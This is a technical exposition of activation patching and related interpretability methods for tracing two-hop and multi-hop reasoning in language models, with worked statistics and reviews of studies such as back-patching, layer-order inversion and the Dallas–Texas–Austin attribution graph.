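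Editing a layer can change the fact a model outputs even if that layer doesn't normally supply it, because each layer adds to a running sum. The edit can add a vector large enough to override what several other layers contribute. Hase and colleagues summarise their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this surprising too, since a layer usually works only if it receives the right input from the layers below.

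The results of Hochman and colleagues suggest a further reason. If recalling a fact takes several steps, an edit can succeed at any step the model needs, even if the knowledge is elsewhere. They also found a second set of layers for most facts, which makes it less surprising that edits work in many places.

A successful edit at a bright cell is therefore weak evidence that the map is right. The edit might have worked as well at a dark cell, so a fair test has to try edits at both. Likewise, if changing "Barack's wife" works best at layer 3 in a model whose x2 column is bright at layer 5, that isn't evidence against an intermediate result at layer 5.

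### How many prompts a cell needs

A cell can also be bright or dark by chance. Suppose a patch gives the predicted answer in a share p of n independent pairs. The 95% interval then extends on each side of p by roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a patch succeeds in 90 of 200 pairs, its success rate is 45%, give or take 7 points. If it succeeds in 9 of 20 pairs, the rate is still 45%, but the margin grows to 22 points, so the effect could be minor or dominant.

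The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, but prompts about the same fact usually aren't. Saynova and colleagues' exact recall set for GPT-2 XL has 1,322 prompts but only 191 different facts, or about seven wordings per fact. If the effects for two wordings of the same fact have a correlation of 0.5, the average over these prompts is only as precise as an average over about 334 independent ones. Two-hop questions that share an entry in f1 have the same problem. The usual remedy is to bootstrap by drawing whole facts at random with replacement, recomputing the average, and repeating this a thousand times or more to see how much the average varies.

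When two patches use the same prompts, it is better to compare them prompt by prompt than by their averages. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report an average drop of 3.68 ± 0.15 from corrupting all heads and 4.75 ± 0.14 from corrupting the circuit, each over 1,000 pairs. With 50 pairs, these intervals would be about 4.5 times as wide and would overlap. But corrupting all heads did less damage in 860 of the 1,000 pairs, and that difference would probably be clear even with 50 pairs.

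A map has many cells, so some will look important by chance. If none of the 480 cells for a ten-token prompt in GPT-2 XL had any effect, testing each at the 5% level would produce about 24 false positives. The measured effect of the brightest cell also tends to be larger than its true effect, because a researcher picks that cell for its high score. Choosing the cell with half of the prompt pairs and measuring its effect with the other half removes this bias.

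If a patch depends on a learned direction, an interval computed over prompts does not include the variation between training runs. Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 experiment with the same code and random seed on a different graphics card. The number of successes that depended on a planted pathway fell from 246 of 1,024 to 66 of 853, and one detector's score dropped by 0.21. They attributed this to small numerical differences that changed the directions the search found. Resampling prompts from a single run would not reveal this variation, so learned patches need several training runs as well as many prompts.

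Researchers can also get false positives by adding pairs until the interval for a cell excludes zero, which is easy to do because patching runs take little compute. If the true effect is zero and the researcher checks at five evenly spaced points, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14% instead of 5%. With ten checks, it is about 19%. Fixing the number of pairs in advance avoids this. A researcher who wants to stop early can divide the 5% among the planned checks, for example by requiring significance at the 0.5% level at each of ten.

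## Applying the method to pretrained language models

A researcher who builds a two-hop task chooses the intermediate result b, gives it a single token, and knows every training example. None of this holds for a pretrained language model, so the same heatmap pattern supports weaker conclusions.

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studies prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the intended intermediate result is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. Biran and colleagues note that the model could instead treat the two relations as one and retrieve the answer without recalling Lennon.

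Names also often span several tokens. Researchers usually examine the last token of a name, but the decisive state can be elsewhere, as it was for "Windows Media Player". The logit lens scores one token at a time, so it can show "John" without identifying which John the model represents.

The training text may even link the question directly to the answer. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is supposed to retrieve the year, 1984, and use it to find the host country. But if "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" appeared in the same training passage, the model may answer from that association instead.

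Biran and colleagues tried to remove such cases from their 82,020 questions. They dropped a question if the model still gave the answer when part of the question was missing, for example if it answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is" or to "The spouse of Imagine is". This removed 10% to 14% of the questions, depending on the model. The filter catches only shortcuts strong enough to produce the answer from the shortened question. A weaker association between "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" would pass and could still contribute to the answer.

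Word order also affects how a trace can be interpreted. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", both relations come before the entity, so the states behind a bright "Imagine" column could encode Lennon, Ono or both. Studies of such prompts therefore rely heavily on decoding what a state contains.

### Early layers for the first step, later layers for the second

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) ran an early test on prompts like "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They tested whether the model's internal recall of Stevie Wonder was stronger when the prompt described him indirectly than when it described someone else. They separately tested whether the model used its stored information about his mother, and took both effects together as a sign of two-hop reasoning.

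Biran and colleagues also asked where each step happens. They used Patchscopes, which decodes a state by patching it into a second prompt. This prompt lists a few names with short descriptions and ends in a placeholder. The state under study replaces the placeholder's state, and the model continues the text. If the continuation is about John Lennon, the state counts as encoding him. They patched each state into every layer in turn and sampled three continuations each time, so a state in a 32-layer model had about 96 chances to produce the name.

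The intermediate result was found in the entity's last column for 41–78% of questions, depending on the model and on whether its answer was correct. The table gives the average layer at which each item first became decodable, for questions the model answered correctly.

| Model (number of layers) | Intermediate result, entity's column | Intermediate result, last column | Answer, last column |
|---|---|---|---|
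| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

In every model, Lennon became decodable at "Imagine" in much earlier layers than Ono did at the end of the prompt. Biran and colleagues conclude that the lower layers resolve the first step and the upper layers resolve the second.

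The last two columns of the table fit this account less well. In three of the six models, the answer appeared in the last column earlier, on average, than the intermediate result. These averages don't establish the order within any one question, because they cover different sets of questions. In LLaMA 3 8B, for example, the intermediate result was decodable there for 37% of questions and the answer for 74%. But the averages are compatible with the last column sometimes receiving the answer, or something close to it, without first receiving Lennon.

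The researchers tested whether information travels from the entity to the last column by blocking attention between the two in seven layers at a time. They also tried to decode the intermediate result from the last column, using Patchscopes and projecting the layer outputs onto the vocabulary. At least one of the three methods gave a positive result for 71–97% of questions. That range doesn't measure how often the model's answer depended on the connection, because a question counted even if only a decoding method succeeded.

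### Back-patching

If the upper layers handle the second step, a model that identifies Lennon too late may have no suitable layers left in which to look up his wife. Biran and colleagues tested this idea on questions the model got wrong although it knew both facts separately. Their method, back-patching, uses a single prompt:

1. Run the prompt and save the state at one position after a late layer.
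2. Run the same prompt again, and overwrite the state at that position after an earlier layer with the saved one.
3. Let the model continue, so that the saved state passes through the intervening layers a second time.

They repeated this for every pair of layers and counted a question as corrected if any pair produced the right answer. This corrected 32–66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the position patched. In the LLaMA models, patching the last position worked better than patching the entity's position.

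A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so each question gets many attempts. If each pair had an independent 0.2% chance of producing the right name by accident, 63% of questions would count as corrected. Real attempts aren't independent, and in LLaMA 2 13B the successes clustered in particular layers, which chance alone wouldn't produce. Still, the result would be easier to interpret if it were compared with the correction rate for saved states from unrelated prompts. Biran and colleagues don't offer back-patching as a practical way to answer questions, because nobody knows in advance which pair will work.

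Even a genuine correction has several possible explanations. The model may have identified Lennon too late, or it may have retrieved too little about his wife and benefited from a second attempt. In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) traced many failures to "relation attribute extraction", the last of the four stages into which they divide factual recall. Back-patching could help with a failure at that stage even if the model had identified Lennon early enough.

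### Whether the steps follow the order of the layers

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) dispute that models generally work through a question one step at a time from lower layers to higher ones. They point out that most evidence for this view comes from two-hop questions, often built from templates. They tested GPT-J (2021) and Llama 3 8B (2024) on MQuAKE, a benchmark with questions of up to four hops.

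The models often failed multi-hop questions even when they could answer every single-fact question involved. Of the two-hop questions that met this condition, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 609 of 1,029 (59%) and GPT-J answered 233 of 531 (44%). Of the four-hop questions that did, Llama 3 8B answered 275 of 672 (41%) and GPT-J answered 42 of 220 (19%). Stronger models from 2026 may do much better.

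Liu and colleagues applied Patchscopes to the questions the models got right. They looked for the first intermediate result at the last token of the subject, the entity from which the chain starts, and for the final answer at the last token of the question. If the model solves the hops in layer order, the intermediate result should become decodable first. In Llama 3 8B, the opposite happened in many cases:

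| Hops | Questions with both decodable | Final answer decodable first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37.2% | 31.5–43.3% |
| 3 | 185 | 46.0% | 38.9–53.1% |
| 4 | 116 | 69.8% | 61.0–77.4% |

Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. They suggest that the model uses all the words so far to recall several entities in parallel, and that attention in the upper layers then selects the one that answers the question. In their account, a step-by-step circuit is the most likely of several paths that contribute to the same answer.

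The averages support the claim in fewer cases than the table suggests. For four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer first appeared at layer 4.2 on average and the first intermediate result at layer 5.6. But for two-hop questions, the intermediate result came first, at layer 4.6, and the final answer appeared at layer 10.1. In GPT-J, the intermediate result came first on average for every number of hops.

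The measure is also sensitive to noise, because it records the earliest layer at which a name appears. Liu and colleagues warn that when Patchscopes decodes a low layer, it can produce common place names, such as countries and cities, whatever the state contains. If each layer had a 5% chance of producing the right name by accident, about 23% of questions would show a false match within the first five layers. If the answers to longer questions are more often common places, false matches could make inversion look more frequent as hops are added. When the researchers kept only the 10% of outputs most similar to their questions, the four-hop gap in Llama 3 8B shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2.

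Decodable information may also go unused, so Liu and colleagues added a noising test. They corrupted the subject with random noise and measured how much each patch lowered the probability of the right answer. In GPT-J, lower-layer states near the end of the question mattered more than states at the subject, and their effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, the model with the clearest inversion, lower-layer states near the end had a much weaker effect than those at the subject.

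Noise on the subject can reach the last column only through attention, so the strong effect in GPT-J shows that this column had already collected something related to the subject that the model used. This could be an early guess at the answer or just the subject's identity, as when a model reads the tokens separately, so the effect doesn't show that the column held the final answer early. Replacing the subject with another that leads to a different answer would help to distinguish the two.

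### Texas and the direct route from Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They broke the model's activity into features, each of which ideally represents one recognisable concept, and graphed how strongly the features influence one another. In the graph, "Dallas" activates features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

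The graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas. This is consistent with the successful swap, because a swap can change the answer even when the direct route is active, as long as the route through the state is stronger.

As an invented example, suppose the route through the state adds 6 to the logit of that state's capital, and the direct route from Dallas adds 2 to the logit of "Austin". Changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" changes both routes, and we assume the direct route from Oakland also adds 2 to the logit of "Sacramento".

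| Run | Logit of "Austin" | Logit of "Sacramento" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Texas replaced with California, "Dallas" kept | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| "Dallas" replaced with "Oakland" | 0 | 8 | −8 |

The swap moves the logit difference by 12, while changing the city moves it by 16. The normalised effect is therefore 0.75, which matches the share of the answer that goes through the state. On the probability scale, the normalised effect would be 0.98, which would show almost nothing of the direct route, and counting changed answers would not detect that route at all. To test whether both routes contribute, a researcher therefore needs to compare the size of the swap's effect with the size of the effect of changing the city. This comparison works only if the swap gives the California signal its natural strength, because an exaggerated signal could overcome a direct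 route of any size.

Swapping only the representation of Texas is more informative than patching the whole state in the "Dallas" column. The whole state can contain both Dallas and Texas, so replacing it with the state from a prompt about Oakland may change both. The patch would therefore not show whether the model uses Texas as an intermediate result or relies directly on "Dallas".

Other researchers have found similar steps in smaller, openly available models. *ADAG* (2026), which automates the description of such graphs, reports that earlier manual work found a very similar circuit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. *MicroLens* (2026) repeats the Texas swap in Gemma-3-4B-it, using the logit lens and the J-lens to translate states into words. With the J-lens, Texas is among the top five words in the "Dallas" column from layer 6 upwards, well before it appears with the logit lens. Texas reaches the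 last column at layer 23, and "Austin" appears there at layer 26. Swapping Texas for California in the "Dallas" column at layer 21 changes the answer to "Sacramento".

These layers are consistent with the model identifying the state, passing it to the last column and then finding the capital. But the swap used a strength setting of 4. If that setting multiplied the signal, the result shows that the model can answer from a strong California signal, but it is weaker evidence of how much the model's normal answer depends on Texas.

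*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) tests whether the pattern holds beyond Dallas. It uses 100 two-hop questions about capitals, half with a US state as the intermediate result and half with a country. An automated pipeline found a group of features for the intermediate result in the attribution graphs for 97 of the questions. Two of the other three graphs contained a suitable feature that the pipeline had not grouped.

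Finding features for Texas is weak evidence by itself, since the word "Dallas" might activate them in any sentence, including one about the city's mayor. The intervention is better evidence because setting the group of features to zero made the right answer less likely, and doubling it made the answer more likely, even for questions the model had got wrong. This shows that the intermediate result influences the answer, but not that the answer depends on it alone, because a direct route from the input tokens could keep the right answer fairly likely when the features are set to zero.

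### Arithmetic without a single algorithm

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan compared sums with the same result and sums with different results, and traced the calculation to MLPs at the last position. This doesn't show how the MLPs do the calculation.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined that stage in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They used patching to find the parts of the model that matter, and traced much of the computation to a small set of MLP neurons. Each neuron follows a simple rule, such as responding when a number falls within a certain range, and makes a matching set of answers more likely. The model produces the right answer when many rules together give it enough support. They call this a bag of heuristics rather than a general procedure for addition.

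Patching a whole state can't distinguish a bag of heuristics from a single procedure. For example, the source might be 41 + 56 = 97 and the destination 25 + 38 = 63. If the model has already computed the answer in the last column, copying that state from the source to the destination gives 97 whether the state holds one code for the sum or the combined output of fifty heuristics.

Patching only some of the neurons could test whether the model works out the tens and the last digit separately. Suppose one group of rules supports answers in a certain range of tens and another supports answers with a certain last digit. If the original answer is 63 and the source's answer is 97, copying only the first group from the source would give 93. A researcher who scored only 63 and 97 would see 63 disappear without 97 replacing it, and might think the patch had damaged the model. Predicting 93 in advance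 would make the same result evidence that the model works out the two digits separately.

This also affects what counts as an intermediate result. A model could produce 63 from partial results such as "between 60 and 70" and "ends in 3", neither of which appears in the textbook method of adding the units and carrying a one. A search for the carried one might fail even if the model computes other intermediate results.

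### Models that reason in hidden states

Some models take extra steps before answering without writing any words. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* examines one trained with a procedure called CODI. The network learns to write out its steps in one mode and to use six hidden steps in another. Each hidden step gives the network a vector to continue from in place of a word. The network has only three layers and was trained from scratch on an artificial task, so the results show how the method applies to hidden steps rather than what large pretrained models do.

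In the two-hop version of the task, the model receives three numbers and computes

$$b = x_1 x_2 + 1 \pmod{50}, \qquad t = b\,x_3 + 1 \pmod{50}$$

The experiment corrupts one input by doubling it, then patches clean states into the corrupted run and measures the share of lost accuracy that each patch recovers. When x2 was corrupted, patching the marker just before the hidden steps recovered 100%, and patching the first hidden step recovered around 80%. When x3 was corrupted, patching the hidden steps recovered nothing, but patching the position that gives the answer recovered 100%. The model therefore processes x2 through the hidden steps and uses x3 more directly, as it would have to if it computed an intermediate result b.

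A second test swapped states between inputs with the same x3 but different values of b, and counted how often the model gave the other input's answer. A third test considered the start marker, the hidden steps and the end marker, and let the answer position read only one of them at a time. With all of them blocked, accuracy fell from 100% to 3.8%.

| Position | Swap gives the other input's answer | Accuracy with only this position left open |
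|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Hidden step 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
| Hidden step 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
| Hidden step 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| Hidden step 6 | 0% | 28% |

The two tests measure different things, so their different results for the start marker and the late steps do not conflict. A swap at the start marker changes every hidden step computed after it, so it can have a large effect even though the answer position takes little information directly from the marker. A swap at step 5 leaves steps 1 to 4 unchanged, and the answer position can still get the original b from those steps. The paper takes the fading effect of swaps at later steps as a sign that these steps are no longer the main route for b. But they may still hold usable copies of b, since step 5 alone supports 47% accuracy. Swapping steps 3 to 6 together would show how much the answer depends on those copies.

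Swapping the whole state cannot show whether it holds the intermediate result b or just x1 and x2 together, because either would produce the other input's answer. The lens and a probe both detected b in the hidden steps, which makes it more plausible that the state encodes b rather than only the inputs.

With four or more hops, the model no longer shows a full chain of intermediate results, and usually only the last one or two are decodable. One reason is that the answer to a long chain often depends little on the early inputs. Multiplying by a number that shares a factor with 50 merges different values. For example, multiplying by 10 leaves only five possible results. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 merge values in this way, so the chance that the last three multiplications all keep every value distinct is about 7%.

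When the modulus is a prime number such as 41, no multiplication merges values, and the model has to track the entire history. Accuracy dropped sharply in this case, and even the last intermediate result was no longer decodable. A second synthetic task, which directly controls how many transitions merge values, showed the same pattern. A weak patching effect from an early input may therefore reflect the task rather than the model. Before treating a weak effect as evidence of a shortcut, a researcher should check how often changing that input changes the correct answer.

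### Moving written reasoning into a direct answer

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, patched activations between two runs of a model on the same question. They used 1,319 school-level maths problems and two pretrained models from 2024, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The model wrote out its reasoning in the source run and was instructed to give only the final number in the destination run. They copied the state of a single token in the written reasoning into the last token of the destination prompt, at the same layer, and let the model continue freely.

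| Model | Direct answer correct | Written reasoning correct | At least one patch gives the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 8.7% | 84.6% | 99.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.8% | 89.2% | 99.7% |

The last column includes problems that the model got wrong even with written reasoning. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that a single state often contains enough information to solve the problem.

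As with back-patching, the figures in that column depend on the number of attempts. The researchers tried every token of the reasoning in about half of the layers, which means about 2,400 patches for a 150-token solution. The average success rate was far lower, between 18% and 33% in LLaMA and between 24% and 35% in Qwen, depending on the layer.

They also ran a control on 100 problems in LLaMA. They took about 65,000 patches that had worked and replaced each copied state with a random vector of the same length. The random vectors gave the right answer 20.7% of the time, so the content of the state matters, but the control doesn't show how to interpret the 99.5%. With about 650 successful patches per problem, random vectors would succeed about 135 times per problem on average, so they could well reach a high score too if one success per problem were enough.

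It is less clear what the states contain. The destination prompt still includes the question, so a patch doesn't need to carry any part of the solution. It might simply make the model ignore the instruction and start writing out its steps, after which it can solve the problem as usual. Several of the results for LLaMA point this way:

- When a patch led the model to write full reasoning, the answer was right 62.5% of the time. When the model gave only a final answer, it was right 10.8% of the time, hardly more often than without a patch.
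- States from verbs worked in 41.8% of cases, compared with 19.2% for states from the results of calculations.
- States from the first quarter of the reasoning worked more often than states from the last quarter (33.6% compared with 22.0%), although the model has completed fewer calculations by then.

Mehrafarin and colleagues take the advantage of verbs and early tokens as a sign that these states hold richer information about the solution. They also found that when the model could write at length, one early location worked for 71–80% of problems, depending on the length limit. An early state could contain a plan for the solution, but a general signal to start reasoning would produce the same pattern and explain why one location works for so many different problems.

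Limiting the continuation is a better way to look for intermediate results. When the model could write fewer than 25 tokens after the patch, states from the last quarter of the reasoning recovered the most problems. Those states probably carry the answer or something close to it. However, the researchers had to search at least 50 combinations of token position and layer to recover that many problems.

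Patching between different problems would separate a signal to reason from information about the solution. If a state from the reasoning about Janet's ducks makes the model solve a problem about train tickets, the state carries no information about tickets and must have changed how the model answers. To find an intermediate result, a researcher could use two versions of the same problem with different numbers, allow only a short answer, and copy the state from the point where the model has just written the first result. If Janet sells her remaining 13 eggs at $2 each in the source and her remaining 9 at $3 each in the destination, a patch that carries only the 13 should make the model answer $39.
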